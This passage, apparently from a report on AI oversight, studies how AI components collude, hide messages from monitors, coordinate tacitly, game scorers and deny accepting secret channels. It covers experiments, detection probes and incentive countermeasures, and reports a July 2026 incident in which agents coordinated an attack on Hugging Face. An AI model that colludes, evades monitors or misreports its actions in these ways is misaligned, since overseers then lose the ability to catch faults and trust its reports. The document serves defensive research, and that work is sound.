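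One commenter on Drexler's 2022 post doubted that anyone could meaningfully restrict communication between models that work over the internet, where the commenter expected most of the economic value to be. Drexler replied that the objection shows only that one of his six measures might fail on some channels. The objection is stronger for a company whose agents negotiate with customers' agents than for the utility, which can keep its critics off the internet. The utility could instead give them a weekly copy of public security warnings, which would be up to a week out of date.

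### Early tests of hidden messages

Even an approved message can contain a hidden one. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) explains why agents might start hiding messages without any general wish to deceive. An agent's total score can be written as J = g + h, where g measures its success at the task and h measures how well it follows the rules. If collusion raises g, and a monitor lowers h only when it detects collusion, the agent scores highest by colluding secretly.

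For example, suppose a component gets a reward of 10 for honest work and 14 for collusion, with a penalty of 6 if the collusion is detected. Open collusion then yields 8, less than honest work, but secret collusion still yields 14. Monitoring therefore removes the incentive to collude openly, but it also gives the component a reason to hide collusion.

Motwani and colleagues tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the abilities that hidden communication requires. GPT-4 did markedly better than the older models, but its results were uneven. Without discussion, it agreed with a copy of itself on a simple scheme about 56% of the time and on a complex one about 16% of the time. When an overseer read the messages, pairs of GPT-4 agents coordinated without detection in about 26% of attempts.

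In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4 confidential information about companies and told it not to reveal any. It refused to give investment advice based on this information until they told it something that the user also knew and that it believed the overseer did not. It then passed the confidential information on in hidden form. This suggests that the utility's overseer should have every fact that the proposer and critics share.

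In 2024, Motwani and colleagues thought monitoring and standard security measures would probably contain the risk of collusion, because the models couldn't use advanced methods. But they warned that the abilities those methods require were improving quickly.

*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Mathew and colleagues in which agents developed hidden communication because it helped them do their task. In one version, training changed the agents' weights. In another, the weights stayed fixed while separate models read batches of labelled results and rewrote the agents' instructions. Some of the resulting strategies survived rewording when the process that produced them had optimised them to do so.

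### What newer models do

Dineen and colleagues removed much of this outside help. Their agents had no private channel, which other researchers have provided, and no code or example to start from. The agents' instructions and weights never changed.

In the main test, a sender knew which of four network connections was malicious and was told to keep this secret. It wrote a summary of an unrelated public report for a receiver, which then chose a connection to block. A monitor rejected any summary that seemed to disclose the secret or go beyond the report. After each round, both agents learned whether the receiver had chosen correctly, and the sender also saw which connection the receiver had chosen. The team scored only when the receiver blocked the malicious connection, so the sender had a reason to disobey.

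The table gives the results after 60 rounds, averaged over ten games for each sender. The receiver and the monitor always ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Sender | Correct final choices | Final messages that passed the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.9% | 94.4% |
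| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8% | 10% |

Sonnet scored below chance because a rejected message counted as a failure. Opus communicated the secret in three of its ten games. The differences suggest that hidden communication depends heavily on the model, so the result from one pair may not hold for another.

The Sol receiver could interpret the final messages because it remembered earlier ones. It chose correctly 26.2% of the time without that history and 95.6% of the time with only the latest eight rounds, so a short memory was almost as useful as a full one.

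The monitor had no such history, which made its task much harder than the receiver's. A monitor that could read past messages and their outcomes might learn what the receiver learned. In a related test, Dineen and colleagues worked out a rule from late messages and the secrets they carried, then applied it to messages from the fourth round. The rule recovered the secrets more accurately than the receiver had at the time, so a complete record could reveal a leak that nobody noticed when it happened.

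Feedback was also important. The researchers took games in which the sender chose among four prepared summaries and, after eight rounds, continued each game in two versions, one that still told the pair whether it had succeeded and one that didn't. Pairs that kept getting this feedback finished about 29 percentage points higher. The utility can withhold the engineer's approval decisions from its critics, who don't need them, but the proposer does need to know whether a proposal was approved.

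These experiments were small, and the secret had only four possible values, or two bits per round. But two bits would be enough to tell a critic which of four parts of a pump update to leave alone.

### Rewording by a separate model

A separate model can paraphrase each message before delivering it, which should destroy any hidden message that depends on the exact wording.

Dineen and colleagues first applied this to pairs of Sol agents that had already learned to communicate. The share of correct choices fell from 98.8% to 45%, still well above chance. For the 28 rewrites they judged to preserve the facts of an accurate original, the number of correct choices fell from 28 to 12.

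Rewording was less effective in three new games where another Sol agent reworded every message from the first round onward. The pairs learned more slowly, but their final choices were right 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the time, compared with 100% in matching games without rewording. Three games are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that agents can learn to communicate through a rewording model. The utility should therefore judge rewording by what its components can do after long use rather than by how well it disrupts a single message.

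Motwani and colleagues give a theoretical reason why some capacity remains. Even a perfect rewording preserves meaning, so a sender can still choose which true thing to say. If the sender picks meaning *i* with probability pᵢ, the entropy of that choice is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The hidden capacity left after ideal rewording is provably at most the entropy of the meaning, H. For example, if a critic can report any one of eight real faults, each equally likely, H is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whatever words the critic uses. Requiring the critic to report every fault in line order removes much of this freedom, although the critic could still leave a fault out.

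Choosing a model to do the rewording is difficult. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), which discusses rewording a model's written reasoning, warns that a weak model might miss important points, while a copy of the model being checked might collude with it. The utility could use a capable model from a third supplier. The paper also warns against rewording only occasionally, because a model could reason in hidden form and then state its conclusion in plain words, which rewording would preserve. Occasionally comparing how a component performs on original and reworded text is still a useful check, because a component that does much worse on reworded text may have relied on something besides the plain meaning.

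Rewording can also introduce errors into a message. Some rewrites in the tests by Dineen and colleagues changed facts, for instance by saying that logs were under active review when they were only available. At the utility, changing "must not exceed 1.5 milligrams per litre" to "should stay near 1.5" could be dangerous. Numbers, units and code should therefore go in fixed fields that the rewording model can't change.

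Motwani and colleagues add that rewording messages causes delay, and that changing their meaning can leave agents with different histories of the same conversation. The sender's history contains the original message, but the receiver acts on the altered one.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents taking a test of hacking skills coordinated on a message board, communicating through a service they shared. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Besides lacking limits on communication, the group lacked diversity, since about 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal model. It also lacked opposed objectives, because agents with impossible tasks all wanted to fool the automated scorer. The plan wasn't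 sensitive to defectors either, since one agent's refusal could hardly have stopped hundreds of others. The investigators had six days on site and couldn't query the main model. They relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and they couldn't rule out that this model, which had taken part in the attack, misled them.

### What the limits cost

Restricting communication leaves each component with less context. A critic that sees only a proposal form may have no record that the engineer replaced a valve last week, so it may object to a setting that the new valve requires. Adding the plant's recent repairs to the form would fix this case, but someone has to anticipate each fact a critic might need.

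Separate components also repeat work. If five critics each run the same ten-minute simulation, the utility uses 50 minutes of computing time instead of ten. A conventional program could run the simulation once and send the result to all five. That saves time without letting the critics write to one another, but an error in the shared simulation would mislead every critic.

Repairing errors also takes longer. Suppose a proposal has three errors, and correcting each one reveals the next. A critic and a proposer that could talk directly might fix all three in half an hour. If the utility delivers reviews once a day, the same repair takes three days. Hourly delivery would cut this to three hours, but it would also give the components more opportunities to signal to each other. For faults that immediately threaten the water supply, the utility needs an alarm that goes straight to the engineer,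 even though the alarm adds another path for communication.

The utility can restrict communication more in some places than in others. The proposer could work freely with a simulator while it drafts an update, because no critic is involved yet. The strictest limits belong between the proposer and its critics, and among the critics, because the engineer relies on their independent judgement.

### Coordination that leaves no message

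Tacit collusion involves no messages for a monitor to read. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studied games in which players succeed by making the same choice without communicating. People often do well in such games by picking an option that stands out, which economists call a *focal point*. For example, when asked to match another person's number between 1 and 100, they might pick 1, 50 or 100.

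Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found that they often coordinated at least as well as people. Models from the same family matched one another's choices more often than mixed groups did. The models did poorly when the natural choice depended on local culture, and more reasoning didn't reliably help them. Most of the tests were games in which the models were told to coordinate, so the results show that they are able to collude but not that they tend to.

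Limiting communication could be much less effective at preventing collusion when one option stands out to every component. Suppose a proposal contains ten faults, and five critics want to leave out the same one but can't discuss which. If each picks at random, the chance that all five leave out the same fault is 10 × 0.1⁵, or one in 10,000. If one fault stands out and each critic independently picks it with probability 0.9, the chance that all five leave it out is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

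The access routine would stand out, because it is the only fault that benefits the critics. Blocking their messages wouldn't make it less obvious.

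## Rewarding components for exposing one another

Blocking messages between the critics doesn't make the access routine less attractive to them. The utility can also change the incentives so that a critic does better by reporting the routine than by ignoring it.

Governments already reward members of human cartels for exposing one another. Idowu and colleagues sort the methods governments use into groups and propose an AI version of each. Their paper doesn't test the proposals, but other researchers have tried several of them or similar ones.

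| Method used on people | Version for AI components | What experimenters have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and bans | A lower score, fewer permissions or removal from the system | Score penalties for price-setting programs and for agents that check each other |
| Immunity for the first to confess | No penalty for the first component to report | Protection for a seller that undercuts its rival |
| Rewards for informants | Bounties for components that report others | Bounties among AI-controlled machines |
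| Sealed bids | Single moves that other components can't see | Hiding a rival's past prices from a seller |
| Staff rotation | New models, partners or overseers at intervals | Replacing one of two colluding agents |

### What a reward means to a component

Fines work on companies because companies need money. An AI component doesn't, so a designer has to choose what to reward it with. During training, a reward makes the rewarded behaviour more likely, whether or not the model pursues the reward itself. Once the model is in use, a designer can describe a score in its instructions, but this affects its behaviour only if it has learned to act on such text. The designer can also give it something it can use, such as computing time, which works only if the model has a use for it.

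The utility buys finished models, so it would mostly rely on scores in the instructions. It could also ask a supplier to train a critic with rewards for finding faults. Such a critic would tend to report the access routine even when nobody was scoring its reports.

### Opposed objectives

Whether proposers and critics have opposed objectives depends on how they are scored, although Drexler expects them to be opposed by default. Suppose the utility gives the critic a point for each confirmed fault and the proposer loses nothing. The proposer can then plant trivial faults for the critic to find, and the critic can ignore the access routine in return. If the proposer also loses a point for each confirmed fault, this exchange lowers its score.

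Unlike that deduction, a shared reward would set the critics against one another. The utility could offer 10 points for each fault, divided equally among the critics that report it. Each gets 2 points if all five report it, but a critic that reports it alone gets all 10, so the incentive to report a fault is strongest when the others ignore it. However, critics may neglect obvious faults, which earn them only 2 points each, to search for obscure ones. A fixed minimum reward for any fault in chlorine dosing would reduce that risk.

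Rewarding components for finding faults also avoids a problem with rewarding confessions. Idowu and colleagues point out that a model may learn a collusive habit without internally representing it as collusion, and so have nothing to confess. A critic can recognise code that opens a network connection even if it doesn't represent itself as part of a collusive pattern.

### Penalties and leniency

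Suppose two components each gain 10 from a collusive plan. There is a 10% chance of detection, in which case each loses 20 and gains nothing. Silence is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

to each of them, compared with 0 for honest work. Although the penalty is twice the gain, it doesn't deter them because detection is so unlikely. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 90. With a penalty of 20, the chance of detection would have to exceed one in three.

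Very large penalties are dangerous when they might fall on the wrong component. Idowu and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with sanctions, because it is hard to trace a collusive outcome to a particular agent or part of its training. If an honest critic had a 5% chance of being wrongly penalized 90 points whenever it agreed with the others, it would lose an average of 4.5 points per agreement. It might start raising pointless objections to look independent.

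Competition authorities increase the chance of detection by offering *leniency*, meaning immunity or a reduced fine, to a cartel member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues cite a European truck cartel that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

In the example, a component that is certain of its partner's silence will report only if the reward is above 7. Doubt makes reporting cheaper to encourage. If the component expects a 30% chance that the other reports first, which would cost it 20, silence is worth

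0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 7 = −1.1.

Amnesty without any payment gives the first component to report a payoff of 0, which is better than the expected payoff from staying silent if there is more than a 26% chance that the other component will report first.

Amnesty without a reward therefore works only if the components mistrust each other. If each is confident that the other will stay silent, both can keep colluding and receive 7 each. A reward of 12 would make reporting worthwhile even for a component that fully trusted its partner.

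The reward also needs an upper limit. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect rewards. In each staged report, one component loses 20 and the other gains the reward, so the pair profits only if the reward is above 20. In this example, the utility should set the reward between 7 and 20. It should also give smaller rewards for late reports, as Idowu and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, a component could take its 10 from the plan before reporting it.

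### Dedicated reporters and false charges

Idowu and colleagues also propose *shadow agents*, components that exist only to find collusion. A shadow agent observes messages and actions without taking part in the work, as the utility's overseer could. It doesn't have to be right every time. In the example, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 40% would make collusion worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 to each component. The paper reports no test of such an agent.

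A component that earns points by accusing others may make false accusations. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that uses deposits to discourage this among AI agents that control machines such as robots and vehicles. Each agent pays a deposit when it joins, and the system can use this money to reward reports. An agent also pays a deposit with each report and loses it if the report proves invalid. A cryptographic signature shows that the report came from a group member without identifying the agent, which makes retaliation harder.

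Suppose the reward is 12, the deposit is 5, and the engineer upholds 90% of true reports and mistakenly upholds 20% of false ones. The expected payoffs are:

True report: 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 5 = 10.3

False report: 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 5 = −1.6

The deposit makes lying unprofitable, but it also discourages honest but uncertain reports. A critic that reported a suspicion with a 10% chance of being right would lose about 0.4 points on average. The engineer would probably want to hear about a one-in-ten chance of an open network connection, so the utility could waive the deposit for faults of that kind.

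Colluders can use deposits too. Liu and colleagues consider groups that require each member to hand over collateral, which a defector forfeits. If the collateral is worth 15, the reward for reporting has to exceed 22 to persuade a component to report, which is above the safe limit of 20. Colluders can only use collateral if they have something of value to hand over, which is another reason to keep computing time and permissions out of the components' control.

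Liu and colleagues report that their scheme suppressed collusion in simulations and physical experiments, with performance close to that of a system without collusion. Their design assumes an honest manager and independent agents that each pursue their own payoff, so the results may not apply to copies that share an aim.

### What collusion-proof contracts cost

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) models the same problem in human organisations. An owner employs a worker and a supervisor, who sometimes obtains proof of how productive the worker is. The supervisor can't forge this proof but can hide it, and the worker can pay the supervisor to do so. To prevent this, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for the proof as the worker would pay to hide it. The owner can also make the worker's pay depend less on performance, which gives the worker less to gain from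 hiding the proof but also less reason to work hard.

At the utility, the engineer is the owner, the proposer is the worker and each critic is a supervisor. Suppose the access routine is worth 10 to the proposer, which can share that value with the critics. A single critic would need a reward above 10 to turn down the largest possible bribe. But if any one of five critics can stop the proposal, the proposer has to bribe all five from the same 10, so a reward just above 2 each is enough. This saving disappears if every critic can use the open connection without reducing its value to the others. Running the pump software in an environment that can't open connections would make the access routine worth less, so the utility could offer smaller rewards.

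In *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort studied agents whose private information is correlated. An employer can check each agent's report against the other's and get an efficient result without overpaying them, as long as they can't collude. If they can, the best collusion-proof contract gives up some of that efficiency.

Each agent in that model also knows things the others don't, which makes a side deal harder to arrange. Copies that read the same proposal know mostly the same things, so preventing collusion between them could cost more than it does in the model.

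### Experiments with prices

Most experiments on changing the payoffs from collusion involve prices. The standard starting point is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. Their programs set prices by *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When a rival cut its price, they lowered theirs too, then gradually raised them again over several periods.

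*Algorithmic collusion in a two-sided market* (2024) describes a study in which a different learning method settled on competitive prices. High prices don't prove collusion. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model in which two short-sighted firms with pricing algorithms can raise their prices to collusive levels even though every channel for collusion is closed.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices. They told each agent to maximise its firm's long-term profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices, but pairs quickly reached prices above the competitive level. The same happened with GPT-5.2 in a later version of the study.

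Small changes to the instructions affected profits and prices. Agents given an extra reminder about long-term profit earned close to monopoly profits. Agents told that lower prices could increase sales charged less, though still more than the competitive price. When Fish and colleagues replaced part of an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars, its prices rose, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation helped keep prices high.

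Chica, Guo and Lerman (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets*, tested a penalty. Two Q-learning platforms each set one price for buyers and another for sellers. The researchers measured collusion on a scale from 0, for competitive profits, to 1, for the profits from setting prices jointly. They chose two markets where the platforms scored above 0.7 and subtracted this amount from each platform's learning signal:

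ρ × [(p_b − p̄_b)₊ + (p_s − p̄_s)₊]

Here p_b and p_s are the platform's prices for buyers and sellers, p̄_b and p̄_s are the average prices across both platforms, the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. With ρ at about 0.2 in one market and 0.3 in the other, the score fell to about 0.3, the level in markets where users gain nothing from one another's presence. Some larger penalties pushed the score below 0, meaning the platforms earned less than they would have by competing.

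The formula penalises a platform for charging more than the average. It doesn't detect collusion, since two platforms with identical high prices receive no penalty. It may work by penalising the first platform to raise its price. An equivalent formula for critics would penalise any critic that reported fewer faults than average, so five critics that all ignored the access routine would receive no penalty.

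Another approach is to protect a defector from retaliation. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2023) trained pairs of sellers whose prices settled 11.75% above the competitive level. When buyers committed to buy for a limited time from a seller that cut its price far enough, its rival could no longer take all its customers by retaliating. Prices then settled 6.23% above the competitive level, closing about 47% of the gap. When the sellers had different costs, the commitment closed 36% of the gap. The utility could similarly guarantee that a critic keeps its role and computing time for its next 50 reviews after it reports a fault.

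These experiments are good evidence that changing payoffs can weaken collusion among agents that exchange no messages, but weaker evidence about components that check one another. The language models that set prices harmed customers while following their owners' instructions, because high prices earned the profit they were told to seek. Critics that ignore the access routine would be disobeying their instructions. Colluding sellers also make a small gain in every round, whereas a critic might have one chance at a large gain.

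### Experiments with agents that check each other

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested incentives on pairs of agents that reviewed each other's work. Each agent checked a piece of code, then decided whether to accept the other's check. The rules allowed an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the log was far too long to send through the channel between them. A correct verdict on the other's work earned 10 points, so accepting usually earned points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive when both agents accepted without reading the complete logs.

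Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under different conditions. The table shows how often the pairs then colluded, across 15 histories per model.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each improper acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
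| Same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row is the best evidence here that a reward may have little effect on a model in use. Pairs that never received points didn't collude, so the points had started the collusion, but most colluding pairs continued after learning that the points had stopped.

The penalty was also quite small, and a larger one might have had more effect. It only cancelled the 10 points earned for accepting correct work, leaving the same 0 points as rejecting it. The explanation added a lot for GPT-6-Luna and much less for the other two models, so the utility should include a message identifying exactly which rule a critic broke, but the message can't be relied on to stop the behaviour.

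Studies also differ on whether a written rule is enough without enforcement. *Institutional AI* (2026) compares markets with no rule against collusion, a rule in the agents' instructions, and a system of fines and credits. According to Cahyono, the written rule was unreliable and the enforced one worked. But Keppo and colleagues brought most of their sellers' prices down almost to cost with an instruction alone.

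Among the changes that kept the agents' memories, removing the cause worked best. When Cahyono told the agents that complete logs now fitted through the channel, they accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces of work. Designers who limit communication therefore risk making a rule impossible to follow. If the utility requires critics to verify a pump's full vibration record but the proposal form has room only for a summary, the critics may learn that waiving the rule is normal.

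Cahyono tested only one kind of task and only pairs that had already colluded. Accepting a summary was also a fairly reasonable response to a rule that was impossible to follow, so agents that deliberately hide a fault might react differently to the same incentives.

### Sealed submissions and rotation

The utility's critics already submit their reviews sealed, as competition authorities recommend for bids. The pricing experiments suggest that the reviews should also stay sealed after the decision. In the study by Fish and colleagues, each agent chose its price without seeing its rival's current price but saw all the prices afterwards, and prices still stayed high. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, pairs of sellers raised prices much less when one seller couldn't see the other's past prices.

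Idowu and colleagues warn that limits on communication may leave a component with no way to expose a plan it is part of. Each critic therefore needs a channel to the engineer that no other component controls.

Regulators rotate their staff because people who work with an industry for years can adopt its way of thinking. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating model versions, partners and overseers for the same reason. Cahyono tested a simple form of this by erasing one agent's memory, which in effect replaced it with a new one.

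If the rewards had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded. But the remaining agent still accepted it in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the rewards continued, collusion usually returned. Within five rounds it was back in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini it was 13 of 15, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded in every run, whether one agent was new or both were.

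Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer used a different model. Replacing one critic is therefore a poor fix while the others keep their memories and the incentive remains. The utility should reset all the critics together and correct the scoring before they start again. Erasing only part of the memory often failed, because the agents' past messages or the recorded reasons for their verdicts could be enough to keep the collusion going.

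### Copies, concealment and replacement models

Rewards work least well on copies that share an aim, because they may not care which of them receives the reward. In the earlier example, staying silent is worth 14 to the pair. If one reports, the pair receives the reward and loses 20, so they gain jointly by reporting only if the reward is above 34. But any reward above 20 makes it profitable to stage collusion and report it, so a reward large enough to make the pair report real collusion would also encourage them to fake it. The utility therefore has to change one of the models or rely on limits to the copies' authority.

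Penalties can also teach components to hide their collusion. Suppose a supplier trains critics on 100 collusive reviews, and its detector catches only the 80 in which the critics openly discuss colluding. Training then discourages open discussion but doesn't penalize the other 20 reviews. The loan agent trained by Farquhar and colleagues also hid its use of nationality from a monitor, though it did so even when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality. A supplier could reduce the risk by keeping one detector out of training and using it only to check the trained critics.

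A penalty that covers too much suppresses useful cooperation. If the utility penalised critics for submitting matching reviews, five honest critics would have to invent disagreements about a sound proposal. The utility should penalise a critic for missing a fault that an inspection confirms, not for agreeing with other critics.

Removing a model that colluded may achieve little if the supplier can replace it with a nearly identical one. Idowu and colleagues describe a developer that changes 1% of a sanctioned model's parameters and releases it under a new name, with a clean record. Nobody has settled how much a model must change before it counts as a different one. The utility can treat each new version from the same supplier as the old model until that version reports the planted faults that the old one failed to report. The supplier, unlike the model, needs money, so the utility can also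 write a financial penalty into the supplier's contract.

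## Testing a composite system for collusion

Suppose the utility wants to know whether its design changes work. It adds the access routine to 100 old proposals, runs them through the system, and finds that all five critics miss the routine in 12 of them. Those misses could be collusion, a shared blind spot or bad luck. The utility may not be able to tell which from the critics' messages alone, so it has to measure separately how its components behave on proposals whose faults it already knows.

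### Measuring actions and messages separately

Nakamura and colleagues built Colosseum around cooperative tasks with a known best outcome. In one task, six agents divide a list of jobs among the software engineers they represent. Each agent knows its own engineer's skills and free hours. The agents discuss the jobs, and then each claims one job or none. The group's score rises with the number and priority of the jobs claimed, and falls with the effort those jobs take and whenever two agents claim the same job.

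Besides the group's loss against the best possible score, the researchers calculate each agent's *regret*, which is the best reward the agent could have got if the others' choices stayed the same, minus the reward it did get. Then:

Coalition advantage = average regret outside the coalition − average regret inside it

If each of two colluders misses out on 1 point and each of the other four agents misses out on 4, the coalition's advantage is 3.

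A language model, GPT-5.4, scores the messages from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5. To check its scores, three people rated 36 of the same transcripts. Their ratings of whether collusion occurred matched the model's fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was only about 0.4 on two questions about attempts to influence other agents, but the people also agreed less with one another on those questions.

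### Nineteen models with a private channel

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and compared their results with those from the same tasks without the channel. In one version the pair had only their ordinary cooperative instructions, and in the other the researchers told them to maximise their joint reward. The table shows how many of the 19 models changed.

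| Change after adding the channel | No prompt to collude | Prompt to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 57.89% (11 models) | 78.95% (15 models) |
| Judge's score rose by at least one point | 10.53% (2 models) | 78.95% (15 models) |

The 57.89% figure (11 of 19 models) is weak evidence that the channel had an effect, because it counts every increase in advantage, however small. If the channel had no effect and each model's result was equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about 32% of the time, and at least 15 would rise about 1% of the time.

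The paper's appendix confirms this doubt. Without a prompt to collude, the average advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with no effect. The judge's average score did rise reliably, by 0.51 (0.35 to 0.71). But on one version of the judge's scale, 1 means very weak hints of collusion and 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In the paper's example of an unprompted private message, one agent tells its partner which job it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which most designers would be happy to see.

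The researchers then ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 versions of the task instead of ten and found a significant gain in advantage of 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). They had chosen this model because its advantage was high in the first experiment, and they describe the result as exploratory. It suggests that some models may act on a private channel without any prompt, but the experiment needs repeating on models not chosen for their earlier results.

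The experiment also can't separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. Two agents with a private channel have more opportunity to plan than the others, and might do better for that reason alone. A third version, in which the pair get an extra channel that everyone can read, would help separate the two effects.

### Coalitions that control supplies

A second task simulates hospitals. Some agents run departments and schedule patients, while one, the provisioner, moves scarce supplies between hospitals. Nakamura and colleagues instructed coalitions, some including the provisioner, to pursue different aims. The table gives losses and regrets on a scale where 0 is the best possible result.

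| Coalition's aim | With the provisioner | Departments only |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit itself without lowering the group's total | Group's loss 0.04–0.09, as in normal operation; coalition's regret 0.02–0.08 | Group's loss near normal; coalition's regret 0.20–0.32 |
| Benefit itself, whatever happens to the total | Same as above | Group's loss 0.07–0.19 |
| Damage the total, even at its own expense | Group's loss 0.16–0.30 | Group's loss 0.13–0.20 with GPT models, 0.07 with Kimi K2 |

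Coalitions with the provisioner achieved their aims more reliably. When they aimed to benefit themselves, the group's total stayed within the normal range, so it could not be used to detect them. A utility that tracked only the number of pump failures could miss such a coalition, so it should also track which components end up with extra computing time, permissions or open connections. These results come from five runs per condition.

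### Communication layouts and two countermeasures

Limiting the links between components also makes it harder for them to check what they hear, a drawback that the earlier tests of hidden messages don't show. In a meeting-scheduling task, Nakamura and colleagues had some agents spread false claims, such as saying that a certain person was away all week. When each liar named a different person, few agents believed the claims if all agents could talk to each other or if a central agent was linked to all the others. In both layouts, any agent could reach any other in at most two steps and check the claim. When all the liars named the same person, belief in the claim grew roughly in line with the number of liars in most layouts.

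Persuasion could also backfire. In the job-sharing task, colluders who claimed to be the organisers sometimes increased their own regret, by up to 2.65 times, because they went for the same job.

The utility's critics can't ask one another whether the engineer replaced a valve, so they need a reliable record to consult. Nakamura and colleagues tested this remedy by showing every agent a record of the targeted person's true availability, which no agent could alter. Agents accepted the false claim in 8 of 40 cases without the record and in none with it, although the liars sent about as many messages as before.

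The other countermeasure was a monitor that read the private channel and posted any deals it found to all the agents. In 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4-mini agents told to collude, the coalition's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42 (*p* = 0.014). The monitor looked for private agreements about who would take which job, so a coalition that hid its deals inside ordinary messages would be harder to catch. Each countermeasure has so far been tried on only one model and one task.

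Colosseum also leaves out much of what matters to the utility. Most of its teams consist of copies of the same model, each task ends after one round of choices, and the researchers always know who is in the coalition. The utility wouldn't know this, and its proposer and five critics could form 2⁶ − 6 − 1 = 57 groups of two or more. If each group had a 5% chance of showing an apparent advantage by luck, about three would show one on average even if every component was honest.

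### Detecting the instruction instead of the decision

Most tests use planted colluders, components that the tester has instructed to collude. A monitor can do well in such a test by detecting the instruction, whether or not the component acts on it. Rose and colleagues had used *probes* to detect colluding groups. Probes are small classifiers that take as input the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) checked whether probes can do well by detecting the instruction.

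Mohsin and Rahman ran 2,500 simulated committee meetings in which three to eight agents discussed a case and then voted. Some agents received an instruction to collude. Others received the same instruction plus a sentence saying they had decided to refuse it. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random colluder above a random refuser, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method scored 0.46. A new probe whose training data included refusers scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the researchers removed the instruction from the text.

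The timing of the test also matters. A rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option distinguished successful collusion from honest meetings almost perfectly after the vote, but was useless before it. A monitor that the utility tests only on finished reviews could likewise be useless while a review is still under way.

Reading the discussion instead would often have failed, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the coalition's option before the vote. The best detector the researchers could build from public positions caught 5% of attempts when they allowed one false alarm per 100 honest meetings. They also ran a code-review task that closely resembles the utility's, in which a board decides whether to approve a change with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check. In that task, colluders succeeded in 316 of 504 attempts, and in 52% of attempts none of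 them argued for approval before the vote.

To study agents' decisions when their instructions were the same, Mohsin and Rahman told some agents about the plan and let them choose whether to join. Of these, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. The best probe trained on such choices caught 45% of collusion attempts at the same false-alarm rate, which is too few to rely on.

It is also unclear whether any of this carries over to collusion that nobody instructed. One of Mohsin and Rahman's probes did no better than guessing on another team's records of spontaneous collusion, while a simple word-counting program did well because those agents discussed their deals openly. Rose and colleagues found that their detectors only partly transferred. If the utility rents its models over the internet, it probably can't use probes anyway, because it can't see the models' internal numbers. It can still include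 refusers in its tests of any other monitor.

### Offering components a way to collude

Another kind of test offers components the means to collude and records whether they accept. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered models playing a bluffing card game a private channel to one other player. Ten of 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time, even when the offer described the channel as secret and unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused that offer but accepted 58% and 100% of the time, respectively, when the description was neutral.

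The game resembles the utility's review process because players can challenge one another's claims. Among the smaller open models that finished the game, about 74% of private messages included a promise not to challenge the partner, and the colluders' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%.

Zeng and Rudzicz then tested four newer models. The first three columns of results show how often each model accepted the channel. The last column shows how often a model that had accepted a neutral offer later denied accepting it, when it believed the observer could see only the model's own report and there was no penalty for accepting.

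| Model | Unfair offer | Neutral offer | Neutral offer, with an evaluator able to see the decision | Later denied accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
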